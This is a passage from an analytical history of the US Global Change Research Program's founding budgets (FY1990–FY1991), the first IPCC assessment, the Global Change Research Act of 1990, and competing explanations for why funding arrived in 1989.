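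For the agencies other than NASA, the restated first-year total is $51.3 million above FY1989, an increase of 43%. NASA's figure doesn't show how much was new, because the $7.0 million increase the agency had requested is not separated from the rest of its $488.6 million. Some of the other agencies' increase may also be reclassification rather than new money. Energy ended up with $22.8 million more than it had requested and the Environmental Protection Agency with $22.1 million less, and the committee did not explain either change.

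Leaving those two out as well gives a cleaner comparison. The National Science Foundation, NOAA, Agriculture and Interior together had $71.8 million in FY1989, requested $106.5 million and received $107.5 million. Congress seems to have given the program roughly what the President asked for, and the new money in the first year was probably about $50 million.

Part of that increase also had a reason other than global change. The National Science Foundation accounted for $14.3 million of the requested increase, a quarter of the total. The committee said this share reflected a commitment by the administration and Congress to double the foundation's support for university research in all fields over five years, so some of the money might have reached earth scientists anyway.

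### Why bring NASA in?

Bringing in NASA's programs had at least two effects that would have appealed to the people involved. It raised NASA's share of the program, which had been mostly ground-based and university research, from 11% to 74%. It also put the money under the agreement that stopped agencies from quietly cutting global change work. NASA was already invested in the planning. Its Earth science division listed the July 1989 plan among the year's milestones and said it had made a "substantial contribution" to it.

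The larger base also made the next request look more modest. The President asked for $374.8 million more in FY1991, which the committee presented as an increase of 57%. If the committee had still counted NASA at the $21.5 million of the original request, the increase would have been about 195%. There is no evidence that the committee changed its count for this reason, but the second request would have been harder to defend without the change.

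### Was the next $374.8 million new?

In FY1991, the agencies may again have increased the focused total by moving existing work into it. This can be tested, because the Committee on Earth Sciences also published figures for the contributing programs in both years in the second request. If the increase had come from moving existing work, the contributing total should have shrunk by about the same amount.

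It grew from $853.8 million to $918.2 million. Together, the two groups rose from $1,513.1 million for FY1990 to $1,952.3 million for FY1991, an increase of $439.2 million, or 29%. This suggests that nearly all of the $374.8 million was a request for additional money.

The agency figures complicate this a little. The Environmental Protection Agency's focused budget was due to rise by $12.8 million while its contributing programs fell by $32.7 million, so the agency would have had less in total and may well have moved some work from contributing to focused programs. At Agriculture, contributing programs were due to rise from $25.4 million to $95.7 million in one year. Growth that fast seems more likely to come from counting existing programs for the first time than from new research. Without Agriculture, the contributing total falls by $5.9 million, far too little to account for the rise in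 the focused programs.

Funding for NASA's contributing programs barely changed, at about $25 million. The agency's increase of $172.4 million was largely for new spacecraft, namely EOS and a series of smaller satellites called Earth Probes that would fly before it.

The test cannot detect work that was in neither table in FY1990 and appeared in the focused table in FY1991. It also compares net totals, so an agency could have moved one program from one table to the other and expanded another to fill the gap. Still, anyone who claims that the second increase was mostly relabelling has the burden of proof.

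Although NASA had the largest share of the budget, less than half of the increase was for space-based work, which was due to grow by $170.0 million, to $502.6 million. Ground-based work was due to grow by $204.8 million, to $531.5 million. The other six agencies together would have more than doubled their spending, from $170.7 million to $373.1 million. NOAA, which had $18.0 million in FY1990, asked for $87.0 million.

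The $1,034.1 million for FY1991 was a request. The government spent $3.7 billion on the program from FY1989 to FY1993. Subtracting the first two years' totals leaves about $2.9 billion for the last three, or roughly $970 million a year. Unless spending fell over those three years, Congress gave the program less than the request in FY1991.

### What the Academy's reviewers thought

The National Research Council's *The U.S. Global Change Research Program* (1990) contains the findings of two panels that reviewed the FY1991 plans, one for the whole program and the other for EOS. The first panel called the program an "appropriate first step" towards reducing the scientific uncertainties about global change.

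The endorsement deserves less weight than the Academy's name suggests. The panel on the whole program had only the committee's short report of January 1990 and a one-page description of each project, so it chose to comment on general concerns. Both panels worked under the NRC's Committee on Global Change, which had helped the agencies define the seven science elements. The National Academies panel was therefore partly approving the NRC's own work when it praised the program for reflecting priorities that scientists had set over the past decade, "primarily through the NRC".

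The National Academies panel's account of the program's origins agrees with the requests. The panel traced the program through the workshops and research plans of the 1980s and left out the Charney report and its successors. It did describe the plans as together providing "a rigorous assessment of the state of science and gaps in knowledge". Research plans and assessment reports therefore overlap more than their names suggest, since planning research well requires first reviewing what is known. But the main purpose of the reports the panel listed was to recommend research.

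The panel called the early spending on satellites "heavy" but "both prudent and unavoidable", because a long record needs instruments that take years to build. The first EOS launch was not due until 1998. The panel also wanted spending in other areas to grow substantially later, so that scientists could make full use of the data.

The EOS panel was more exacting, because it examined whether the science supported NASA's preference for large satellites. To study clouds, researchers need several measurements of the same scene at the same moment, because the processes happen quickly and some readings are needed to interpret others. The panel concluded that this required at least one large satellite, as did studying the exchange of trace gases. It found no such argument for the second series of EOS satellites, whose work several smaller craft could probably do. NASA estimated that the large version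 would be cheapest, but only by a small margin. If money ran short, the panel preferred delaying EOS to weakening the smaller missions due to fly sooner. It also warned of a gap in measurements of the energy the Earth receives and gives off, which is central to the greenhouse question.

The reviewers wanted to discourage the relabelling of older projects "only peripherally related" to the program's goals. They suggested "zero-based" planning, in which the agencies would build each element's list of projects from scratch every time. They also asked the committee to identify contributing programs consistently.

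The panel's most awkward finding was that the program still lacked a clear definition of the modelling capability the country required and "a workable plan for interpreting and delivering the results" to policymakers. This was awkward because the government had justified the spending by the need for predictions that could guide policy. In the FY1991 request, prediction received $89.7 million, under 9% of the total. That small share does not in itself show a problem, because models cost less than satellites and are of little use without measurements, but a program meant to inform decisions also needs people to turn its results into advice.

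### Less than one percent for the human side

Research on how people cause global change and are affected by it, labeled "human interactions," had the weakest position in the budget. It had $22.0 million in the first request, or 12% of the total. In the restated FY1990 figures, it had $4.8 million out of $659.3 million, about 0.7%.

The percentage fell partly because of the large NASA total, but the money also fell by more than three quarters. The Environmental Protection Agency had requested $16.4 million for this element, mostly for policy studies. A year later, neither the focused table nor the contributing one listed any EPA money under human interactions for FY1990. The committee's footnote does not explain where the money went. Congress may have refused it, or the agency may have put the studies under another heading or outside the program.

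For FY1991 the President requested $15.0 million for the human interactions element, an increase of 212% by the committee's figures. The money would have paid mainly for basic data on population, land, water and energy use, for studies of how economic forces lead people to clear forests, and for ways to weigh environmental goals against economic ones. The reviewers wanted the element "better defined and more adequately funded". Even after the increase, it would have received less than a fifth of the $80.9 million requested for solid earth processes, which included volcanoes and movements of the Earth's crust.

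## What did the first IPCC report say, and did it come in time?

The IPCC was still drafting its first assessment when Allan Bromley sent the second budget request to Congress in January 1990. The Committee on Earth Sciences mentioned the panel in that request only as a body with an assessment under way, so the IPCC's findings cannot have justified either of the requests that founded the program. They could still have affected the law of November 1990, the next budget and the climate treaty. American agencies had a large part in creating the panel, and some of them wanted it, as the White House wanted the research program, to provide more knowledge before anyone committed to a policy.

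### Why governments wanted a panel of their own

Mostafa Tolba, head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), left the 1985 Villach conference wanting a climate treaty. He had just helped negotiate one on the ozone layer and thought he could do it again. He wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging the United States to act. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, traces the IPCC largely to the American reply. Agrawala had worked for the panel in 1994–95, though he also criticizes it.

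An interagency board discussed Tolba's letter in 1986, and the agencies disagreed. The Department of Energy objected to basing a treaty on the Villach conclusions because government officials had not prepared them. Agrawala suspects resentment played a part, since the department was preparing its own assessment, was competing with the Villach organisers for the same scientists, and had tried without much success to promote its work at the conference. The White House considered the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to take part in settling the disputed science first.

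The agencies compromised by recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. The Energy Department got a role for its officials, the White House gained time, and the two agencies that favoured a treaty got a process that made one more likely.

An international expert group, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, already existed. UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions had appointed its six members, including Bert Bolin and Syukuro Manabe, in July 1986. But the group had no budget and no duty to report to any government, and Bolin later said it lacked power.

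In an intergovernmental body the members are states, which nominate the scientists. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter on the panel's beginnings, gives two reasons for this arrangement. One was to win countries' trust. Bolin told the climate scientist Stephen Schneider that many countries, especially developing ones, did not believe assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. The other was that the United States wanted more control over any discussion of emission limits, and its officials particularly did not want Tolba to run climate as he had run ozone. When the panel divided its work among three groups, Britain chaired the one on science, the Soviet Union the one on impacts and the United States the one on responses. American officials reportedly used that chair to argue that their domestic efforts were working and that nothing more was urgent.

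The plan for the IPCC predates the hot summer of 1988, which many people assume produced the panel. The WMO's executive council asked for an intergovernmental body in 1987, in June according to Agrawala and in May according to *Origin and Design*. The WMO invited governments to join in March 1988, and the panel first met that November. Agrawala allows that the 1988 drought and a large conference in Toronto that June may have raised interest in the new panel, but they had no role in the decision to create it.

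Agrawala also argues that governments did not strictly need another assessment. He thinks the science of warming in 1985 was probably at least as strong as the science of ozone loss had been when governments signed the ozone treaty, and much stronger than the science of acid rain when they signed a treaty on air pollution in 1979. But limiting carbon dioxide could mean rebuilding the energy supply of whole economies, and no group of influential governments was pushing for it. If Agrawala is right, the panel's main value was that governments would find it harder to dismiss a report they had helped to produce. The dates of the resolutions are well established, but much of his evidence about motives comes from interviews and officials' recollections, and he admits that the design work inside the US agencies is "still shrouded in mystery".

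### What the 1990 report said

The IPCC's science group produced its report, *Climate Change*, in under two years. It drew on twelve international workshops and 170 scientists from 25 countries, and about 200 more scientists reviewed the draft. John Houghton, who chaired the group, conceded in the foreword that the report could not accommodate a minority of opinions. The lead authors included Manabe, whose models had helped to set Charney's range, and Francis Bretherton, whose committee had written NASA's plan for studying the Earth as a system, so some of the people who assessed the research had also planned it.

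The IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* sorted its statements by how well the scientists could support them. The scientists were "certain" that a natural greenhouse effect already keeps the Earth warmer than it would otherwise be. They were also certain that human emissions were substantially increasing greenhouse gases in the air, and that this would warm the surface further on average. In January 1990 the Committee on Earth Sciences had stressed that the effect on climate was uncertain, but the IPCC scientists were much more precise about which part was uncertain.

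The first IPCC report calculated "with confidence" that carbon dioxide had caused over half of the added greenhouse effect so far, and that emissions of the long-lived gases would have to fall by over 60% immediately to hold concentrations at the 1990 level. The cut has to be that large because these gases leave the air very slowly, so steady emissions keep raising their concentrations. If people had stopped emitting carbon dioxide in 1990, about half of the increase they had caused would still have been in the air in 2100. Methane breaks down within about ten years, so a cut of 15 to 20% would have been enough.

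The panel predicted, "based on current model results", that if governments did little to limit emissions, the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade during the twenty-first century, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. The temperature would be about 1°C above its 1990 level by 2025 and 3°C above it before 2100. Progressively stricter controls would reduce the rate to between 0.2 and 0.1°C per decade. Without controls, sea level would rise by about 6 centimetres per decade. Charney's panel had estimated the eventual warming without saying when it would occur, whereas the IPCC gave officials a rate they could compare with the working life of a power station or a sea wall. The IPCC had low confidence in the regional details, as Charney's panel had in 1979.

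The panel was most guarded about whether greenhouse warming had begun. Temperatures had risen by 0.3 to 0.6°C over the previous hundred years, and the five warmest years on record were all in the 1980s. This rise fitted the models, but it was also about as large as natural variation. It could be mostly natural, or natural cooling could have hidden part of a larger greenhouse warming. The scientists judged that unequivocal detection was "not likely for a decade or more". Their forecast helps explain why, since at 0.3°C per decade it would take another one to two decades to match the previous century's warming.

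The main uncertainties the panel listed were the sources and sinks of greenhouse gases, clouds, oceans and polar ice sheets. The first three were already among the top priorities in the Committee on Earth Sciences' plan of July 1989. The international panel would have seemed to confirm the American plan to a member of Congress who compared the two documents, but that support is weaker than it looks because the documents shared some authors. The scientists asked for more support for climate research, "especially in developing countries", but gave no amounts. They described their summary as "neither an academic review, nor a plan for a new research programme".

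### The two calendars

| Date | US research program | IPCC and the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 1987 | William Graham charters the Committee on Earth Sciences | The WMO asks for an intergovernmental assessment |
| November 1988 | | The panel first meets |
| January 1989 | FY1990 request, $190.5 million | |
| January 1990 | FY1991 request, $1,034.1 million | |
| February 1990 | | Lead authors discuss the first draft of the science summary |
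| May 1990 | | The science group agrees its summary at Windsor, England |
| August 1990 | | The panel completes its full report |
| September 1990 | Agencies' proposals for FY1992 due at OMB, on the usual calendar | |
| November 1990 | Global Change Research Act | |
| 1992 | | Governments sign the climate treaty |

On the usual budget calendar, the agencies would have sent OMB their FY1991 proposals in September 1989, five months before the lead authors discussed a first draft of the summary.

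American scientists who attended the workshops could have told officials what to expect before the report was published. They would have had little new to say about climate sensitivity, though, since the IPCC kept the range that the Academy had been giving since 1979. The panel's existence may have mattered more than its findings. The United States chaired the group on responses and a treaty was in prospect, which may have given the White House a new reason to want better science of its own. This is plausible, but the passing mention in the second request is weak evidence for it.

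Congress was deciding how much of the FY1991 request to grant from spring to autumn 1990, so members could have read the Windsor summary before they voted. They seem to have granted less than the President requested. If the IPCC's report helped, it helped to defend a figure that officials had already chosen. The FY1992 request was the first that the agencies could have finished after seeing the full report, and by then the program already had a structure, a budget table and a previous request of over a billion dollars.

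The report had its clearest effect on the treaty talks. Houghton wrote that he expected it to provide a firm scientific foundation for the negotiations. Jean Ripert, who chaired them, told Agrawala that because the panel was intergovernmental, many government officials had learned about the problem and become more willing to negotiate. He considered this key to the signing of the treaty in 1992. Ripert was speaking several years later about a process close to his own work, but he had watched the delegations at first hand. Taking part did not commit governments to anything. The IPCC stated in its 1990 overview that the report reflected experts' technical assessment and not government positions.

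### What Congress wrote into law

The President signed the *Global Change Research Act of 1990* (U.S. Congress, 1990) on 16 November, three months after the IPCC finished, but the Act's text contains little evidence that the report prompted it. The bill was number 169 in the Senate, which numbers bills in order of introduction. A senator must therefore have introduced it very early in the Congress that first met in January 1989, well over a year before the Windsor meeting, though members could have rewritten it later.

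Congress opened the Act with six findings:

- Human activities are contributing to changes that "may significantly alter the Earth habitat within a few human generations".
- These changes "may lead to significant global warming", which could harm farming, fisheries, coasts, health and the economy over the next century.
- Chlorofluorocarbons are rapidly weakening the atmosphere's protection against ultraviolet radiation.
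- Effective policies will depend on greatly improved scientific understanding, and on being able to tell human-induced change from natural change.
- New developments in Earth science, observing systems and computing make large advances possible.
- A good federal program will need efficient coordination among agencies.

The Act's wording on warming is weaker than the IPCC's. Scientists had told governments in May that they were certain of some additional warming, and Congress wrote in November that there "may" be significant warming. The two statements are compatible, because scientists could be certain of some warming without being certain that it would be significant, but a drafter who wanted to rely on the IPCC could have used much stronger language. Congress was more definite about ozone loss, which scientists had already measured. The last three findings repeat the case that the Committee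 on Earth Sciences had made for the budget. In the part of the Act that set up the program, Congress named the International Geosphere-Biosphere Program and the National Research Council but did not mention the IPCC.

Nor did it set a sum of money there, so the Act protected the arrangement more than the amount.

Congress put more emphasis than the budget requests had on making the research useful for policy. It told the committee to choose research priorities that would "provide usable information on which to base policy decisions", and to consult the people who would use the results. It also wrote that nothing in this part of the Act should "preclude or delay" federal action on ozone loss or climate change. Because the program was justified by uncertainty, officials might use the research as a reason to wait. The clause removed a legal excuse for doing that, though it could not make them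 act.

Section 106 requires the committee to report to the President and Congress at least every four years, interpreting the program's findings and discussing how uncertain they are. The report must also analyse the effects of global change on farming, energy, water, transport, health, human society and biological diversity, among other subjects, and project major trends 25 to 100 years ahead. Charney's panel had avoided nearly all of this, and the FY1991 request had set aside very little for research on the human side of global change.

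Under the Act, the funded research must produce an assessment, which is then a continuing reason to provide more money. The common account describes only how assessments bring in funding. Awkwardly, the committee that prepares the assessment also plans the research and advises agencies on their budgets, so it reports on a problem that its members receive money to study. Congress required the National Research Council to evaluate the research plan but not the assessments, though the Academy has reviewed those too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025).

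### The program and its assessments since then

On a plain reading of the Act, the first national assessment was due by late 1994, but it came out in 2000. The second came out in 2009, after a federal court in California ruled in 2007 that the delay was illegal, and the others followed in 2014, 2017–18 and 2023. In 2023 prices, the program's reported spending more than doubled from $1.03 billion in FY1990 to $2.29 billion in FY2000, a decade in which it delivered no national assessment. By FY2023 it was $4.25 billion. The growth is approximate, because the Congressional Research Service's starting figure appears to be the restated FY1990 total, which already included NASA's older programs, and agencies have since changed what they count. Still, it is hard to attribute the growth to the assessments Congress had ordered.

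The office that coordinates the program is small. In FY2020 it cost $8.1 million, about 0.3% of the spending it tracked, and in August 2022 it had three federal employees on loan and 25 contractors. That made it easy to stop. In April 2025 the Trump administration reportedly cancelled the contract that supplied the contractors and dismissed the sixth assessment's authors. By 2 July the program's website was inactive. The agencies' research money was separate, although the administration was also cutting their climate research.

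The administration also pulled back from the IPCC. In February 2025 NASA ended a contract that supported the panel's group on limiting climate change, according to *Trump Is Attacking Climate Science. Scientists Are Fighting Back*, an opinion article in The New Republic. The agency's chief scientist also lost her place as the group's co-chair. In 1988 American officials had been keen to chair the panel's work on responses to climate change.

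The administration reconstituted the program's office in 2026 under Matthew Wielicki, a critic of climate science and former University of Alabama geochemist (Waldman, *The administration has a new climate change office*, July 2026). According to Spring and Waldvogel, in *White House appoints climate science critic to lead key climate program*, the White House said it wanted to ensure that the program "fulfills its legal mandate", while critics pointed out that Wielicki had no training in climate science.

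In September the program proposed to amend the 2023 assessment. The Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration wants to revise the latest National Climate Assessment* (2026) reports that officials want to declare its highest-emission scenario implausible and keep it out of authoritative federal documents. Climate scientists already agree that the scenario is implausible and plan to drop it from the next IPCC report, but the assessment's authors had used it as one possible pathway, not as a forecast. The main objection is that the administration did not consult those authors before proposing to change a finished report. In Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026), specialists also question whether the amendment follows the federal rules for influential scientific assessments.

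Some of the dismissed authors have continued their work outside the government. *Research Priorities for Robust Climate Assessments in the United States* (2026) draws on their expertise to identify which topics are ready for a new assessment and which need more research first. The Act is still law, and the sixth national assessment is due in 2027.

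## Why did the money come in 1989 and not in 1979?

The accepted range for climate sensitivity was 1.5 to 4.5°C in both 1979 and 1989, so a new estimate of the warming cannot explain the timing. In between, scientists counted methane and the chlorofluorocarbons along with carbon dioxide, which brought the expected warming forward, and several of the warmest years on record came in the 1980s. Even so, when the Committee on Earth Sciences first met in 1987, two years after Villach, OMB told the agencies to expect no new money. In January 1989 the White House asked Congress for $56.6 million more than the agencies were spending, and a year later for another $374.8 million.

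OMB changed its mind in under two years, and there are four serious explanations. They imply different dates, amounts and recipients for the money.

| If the cause was... | The money should have come... | The amount should have been... | It should have gone to... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority built up by the assessments | At any time after 1979, once someone drew on it | No particular sum | The gaps the panels named, such as clouds and oceans |
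| Events: ozone, drought, an election | Within a budget or two of 1987–88 | Larger after more public alarm | Subjects in the news, such as ozone and farming |
| Agencies' own purposes | When their joint plan was ready | As much as OMB would allow | The agencies that did the planning |
| Reluctance to regulate | When pressure to regulate became serious | Enough to look like action | Earth science, with little for policy studies |

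### Authority built up by the assessments

A report can bring in money years after it appears. Charney's panel and its successors may have settled the question of whether the Earth would warm, so that when politicians finally wanted to respond, nobody had to argue it from the beginning.

Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *Global Warming* (1990), a review for a House subcommittee, that the Academy had predicted a warming of 3 to 8°F, which is Charney's range converted to Fahrenheit and rounded. They treated this range as the settled view of scientists, though they described the regional effects as very uncertain. Members of Congress had been learning the same thing for years. After the two reports of October 1983, groups of senators sat through hours of lectures on greenhouse gases, according to the American Institute of Physics. One government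 scientist later remarked that many in Congress had "for the most part accepted the potential Doomsday scenarios".

A comparison with the early 1970s gives some support to this explanation. Droughts put climate in the news then too, but scientists disagreed about the danger, and the result was the 1978 Act and its small office. By the 1988 drought, every Academy panel on the question in the previous nine years had expected warming, and a request for a billion dollars followed within two years. But the agencies also had plans for a joint program in 1988 and no such plans in the 1970s, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of scientific agreement.

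The explanation accounts poorly for the date, since the authority was available in 1983 and the Reagan administration was not drawing on it. It does not predict the size of the budget. It better explains how the money was divided, because the committee's top climate priorities matched Charney's worries about clouds and the ocean. But modellers at NOAA and NASA would have known about the weakness in modelling clouds without the Academy, since the panel had learned of it largely from their models.

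Scientific agreement was probably a condition for the program. It is a poor candidate for the trigger.

### Ozone and the Congress of 1987

In 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, the United States and many other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals responsible. The American Institute of Physics concludes that the treaty proved the world could act on an atmospheric threat if the threat was well publicised, convincing and immediate, and acting on it did little harm to anyone. Chemical companies had found that they could switch to other products at a profit. Warming met few of these conditions, but some officials at the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency hoped to repeat the success with greenhouse gases.

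Congress was already working on climate change before the hot summer of 1988. Members introduced several climate bills in 1987, four of which mentioned global warming by name. *Usable information for policy* cites Senate Commerce Committee proceedings on global change research from July of that year. In December Congress passed the Global Climate Protection Act, introduced by Senator Joe Biden, which directed the President to develop a national policy through the Environmental Protection Agency. The Reagan administration opposed it. By early 1988 some in Washington were seriously studying a carbon tax.

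### What Hansen told the Senate

In the summer of 1988, a drought was so severe that barges could barely navigate the Mississippi. On 23 June, when the temperature in Washington reached 98°F, James Hansen testified to the Senate energy committee. The transcript of Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, contains three claims of quite different strength.

The first was a measurement showing that 1988 had so far been the warmest year since instrumental records began about a century earlier. He added that the four warmest years had all come in the 1980s.

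His second claim was about the cause of the warming. By 1988 the world was a little over 0.4°C warmer than its average for 1950 to 1980. Hansen put the probability of a chance warming of that size at about 1%, so he was 99% confident that the warming was a real trend. The 99% applied only to the trend, though people often attach it to the greenhouse effect. He linked the warming to the greenhouse effect separately, by finding that it was about as large as his model had calculated and by pointing to details such as a cooling upper atmosphere above a warming surface. The cooling is useful evidence because a brighter Sun would be expected to warm both. He called this a "very strong case" and said that, in his opinion, scientists had detected the greenhouse effect.

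The 1% figure depends on how much the temperature varies naturally, and a 30-year baseline provides little information about swings that last a century. Hansen also conceded that the detailed pattern was "at best just beginning to emerge". Both points help explain why most of his colleagues would not claim as much as he did.

The third claim was that hot summers were becoming more likely. Hansen defined a hot summer as one that would have ranked in the hottest third of summers between 1950 and 1980. In his model, the chance of one in Washington rose from 33% to 40–60% by the late 1980s and 55–70% in the 1990s. On the late-1980s figures, between about a sixth and just under half of hot summers would not have occurred in the old climate. Nobody could say whether any particular summer was one of these, and Hansen himself said that "we cannot blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect."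 He finished by asking for better models and more global observations.

Reporters at the hearing understood the caveat. The Associated Press (2018) reprinted its original story, which opens by saying that warming has arrived but that the current drought "can't be blamed on it". Press coverage lost this distinction over the summer. By 1 September, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Greenhouse Effect’* (1988) reported that a NASA scientist had told Congress that warming and the drought "may be linked".

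Scientists who studied the drought found more ordinary causes in the Pacific. *Origins of the 1988 North American drought*, by researchers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research and NOAA, traced the dry conditions on the West Coast and in the Northwest to the El Niño of 1986–87, but the drought in the northern Plains came on quickly after record low rainfall from April to June 1988. In *The 1988 US drought linked to anomalous sea surface temperature*, Palmer and Branković used a weather model to run 30-day forecasts from the conditions of May 1987 and May 1988, then a third that combined the 1988 atmosphere with the 1987 sea temperatures. They found that much of the difference between the two years came from sea temperatures. Later work, summarised in NASA Earth Observatory's *Remembering the Drought of 1988* (2000), attributed the drought on the Great Plains directly to La Niña,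 an unusually cold tropical Pacific.

Scientists could explain the event most likely to have frightened voters without invoking greenhouse gases, although this does not rule out a small contribution from them.

### The election, and how well events fit

Days after Hansen testified, a conference in Toronto called on governments to start acting against warming. More bad news kept the environment in the presidential campaign. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Seizes Initiative* listed shrivelled crops, a thinning ozone layer, choking city air and bloody syringes on New York beaches. At the end of August Vice President George Bush, who was trying to separate himself from Reagan, promised a global conference on the environment within a year of taking office. He said in a speech that people who felt powerless against the greenhouse effect were "forgetting about the White House effect" (Los Angeles Times,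 1988).

The timing fits very well. On the usual budget calendar, the agencies would have sent their FY1990 proposals to OMB in September 1988, at the end of that summer and in the middle of the presidential campaign.

The size of the increase fits national alarm as the cause only if one accounts for the budget schedule. An extra $56.6 million was a modest response to that alarm, but the agencies had begun that budget in about the spring of 1988, before the heat. The first budget they could plan entirely after the drought was FY1991, which rose by $374.8 million.

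The drought is worst at explaining how the money was divided among agencies. Farmers had just lost their crops, yet the Department of Agriculture got the smallest requested increase of the seven agencies in the first budget, both in dollars ($4.4 million) and in percentage terms. If the drought persuaded officials to pay for research, it seems to have had little influence on what they funded, at least in the first year. Agriculture did much better in the second year.

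### Agencies with programs to build

Lambright, and in part Pielke, attribute the initiative to government managers at NOAA, the National Science Foundation and NASA, who offered OMB a joint budget. The American Institute of Physics points out that physicists and astronomers had developed this way of asking for money in the 1960s. Leading scientists settled their disagreements in private, agreed on a short list and put their joint prestige behind it, and budget officials funded a request more readily when nobody in the field was attacking it.

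GAO's description of the White House science office (OSTP) strengthens this case. OSTP's appropriation for FY1989 was $1.6 million, its lowest in ten years and 35% of the 1978 figure, and key posts were vacant. An office so short of money and staff could not have designed a program and imposed it on seven agencies. The agencies did the committee's staff work themselves.

An older office, the National Climate Program Office, already had legal authority over climate research under the 1978 Act. It had 12 people to analyse a budget of about $200 million, but it ranked low within NOAA, under the chief scientist. GAO suggests that the committee was set up partly because this office had failed to deal with global change. The committee's budget was the first for which OMB and the agencies had worked out a common framework for reporting, priorities and gaps. According to GAO, the resulting total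 was "a mixture of what the participants perceived was the appropriate investment".

This explanation accounts for the date without relying on the weather. After the committee's false start in 1987, FY1990 was about the first budget it could have prepared properly.

It also fits how the money was divided, though NASA's share is surprising. The three agencies that wrote to OMB had 47% of the FY1989 spending and were to receive 57% of the first increase, but only $7.0 million of that increase was for NASA, about the same as for Energy. In the second request, NASA's increase was the largest in dollars but would raise its budget by only 35%, while the other six agencies together were to more than double theirs. Of the money for those six, the National Science Foundation and NOAA had 43% of the starting budget and 58% of the increase.

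NASA was the largest agency in the program. It had reason to take part, since public enthusiasm for space had flagged in the late 1970s, Congress had cut its budget, and studying the Earth offered a new purpose for satellites. The American Institute of Physics says that more than half of the program's money went to NASA's Mission to Planet Earth, the satellite program that included EOS. But NASA had most of the total because it relabelled existing work and because its satellite series later grew costly. The division of new money in the founding requests fits a coalition of three agencies better than a program built around NASA.

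Better coordination does not fully explain the size of the budget. Agencies always want more money, as the Energy Department's 1977 bid showed. Coordination can explain why OMB would look favourably on the request, but not why it would suddenly pay during a period of deficits, after refusing the same agencies in 1987.

### Research in place of regulation

President Bush had promised to fight the greenhouse effect but did not want to limit coal or oil, so he had to offer something else. Research was available, affordable and hard to oppose. Plenty of evidence shows that his administration saw it this way, and much of it comes from Bush himself.

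On 5 February 1990, President George H.W. Bush told delegates to the IPCC that funding for the US global change research program would rise by nearly 60%, the largest such commitment any nation had made. He described the goal as "matching policy commitments to emerging scientific knowledge" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), but he made no commitment to limit carbon dioxide. Daniel Becker of the Sierra Club called the speech "a gross disappointment" and complained that it dealt more with economics than with the environment (*Bush Cautions Against Global Warming Steps That Burden Industry*, Los Angeles Times).

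The promised White House conference took place in April. In *Remarks at the Opening Session of the White House Conference*, Bush (1990) described two scientists he had seen on television. One expected the world to be as much as 9°F warmer by the end of the next century, and the other warned of impoverishing the country for "a warming that never comes". "What we need are facts," Bush concluded, and so he had asked Congress for over a billion dollars. The contrast was misleading because the two views did not have equal support among scientists. The following month, the IPCC's scientists declared themselves certain of some additional warming. In his closing remarks, also held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, Bush supported a climate convention "if a decision is made that environmental action is needed".

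Private evidence supports the same conclusion. The American Institute of Physics reports that John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, was convinced that global warming was an illusion and suppressed discussion of it. A White House memorandum that became public by accident recommended answering concern about warming by raising "the many uncertainties". According to E&E News' *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy*, Richard Schmalensee, one of Bush's economic advisers, called climate change a theory in a 1990 memo. The Washington Monthly's *Beating Around the Bush, Part II* (2015) also gives a motive. Bush's top aides thought that cutting fuel use would put American industry at a disadvantage. But the memorandum concerned what officials should say in public, and none of these sources shows anyone choosing a budget figure to delay regulation.

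The administration also did not oppose regulation in general. In March 1989 Bush backed an end to chlorofluorocarbon production by 2000. In June he proposed cutting the emissions that cause acid rain and smog. The proposal was the first major overhaul of the Clean Air Act by any administration in over a decade, according to a White House fact sheet (1989). He signed the Global Change Research Act one day after the new clean air law. He offered limits on these pollutants, but for carbon dioxide he offered research and measures he could defend on other grounds, such as tree planting and energy efficiency. His officials would have had to interfere with the whole energy supply to do more about carbon dioxide.

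Not everyone in the administration agreed either, and policy stalled while the research budget went ahead. A few days after the inauguration, the new Secretary of State, James Baker, told an IPCC meeting that the world could not wait until scientists had resolved every uncertainty. The columnist Tom Wicker, quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, found this a striking subject for a first major statement. *Disputes Hinder Action on World Warming Trend*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that by May 1989 the White House was admitting to internal disputes and American delegates in Geneva had withdrawn a plan to call for a climate convention. In February Bush had promised an executive order defining each agency's role, but GAO found that it had still not appeared in November.

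However, reluctance to regulate can explain the timing only in combination with the events of 1987 and 1988. Neither Carter's officials nor Reagan's took any serious step to limit emissions, and neither built a large research program instead. They faced no pressure to act, so they did not need research as a substitute. It became valuable only when Congress was considering carbon taxes, other governments wanted a treaty and a presidential candidate had promised results.

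The first request also came from Reagan's appointees. William Graham's office published it in January 1989, and Bush adopted it in his February budget message. The argument that research was a substitute is therefore much stronger for the second request, because of both its size and its timing. Bush announced the second increase to the delegates who were doing the preparatory work for a treaty.

The division of the money may reflect a wish to postpone policy choices. The "human interactions" element nearly disappeared after the first request, and most of what it lost was policy studies. The Department of Energy did not gain much either. According to GAO's *Greenhouse Effect*, it asked for $28 million for warming research in FY1990, an increase of $5 million. It also asked for $330 million more for energy work related only indirectly to warming, nearly six times the increase for the whole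 global change program. Much of the government spending that might have affected emissions was outside the climate budget and did not have to be justified on climate grounds.

### Did policymakers get what the law promised?

If research was a substitute for policy, we would expect the program to have produced good science that was hard to use. Roger Pielke, a political scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis on the program, concluded that this is roughly what happened. In *Usable information for policy*, he found that the committee in charge fell short of the 1990 Act's demand for usable information, and that the government replaced the committee in 1994 partly for that reason.

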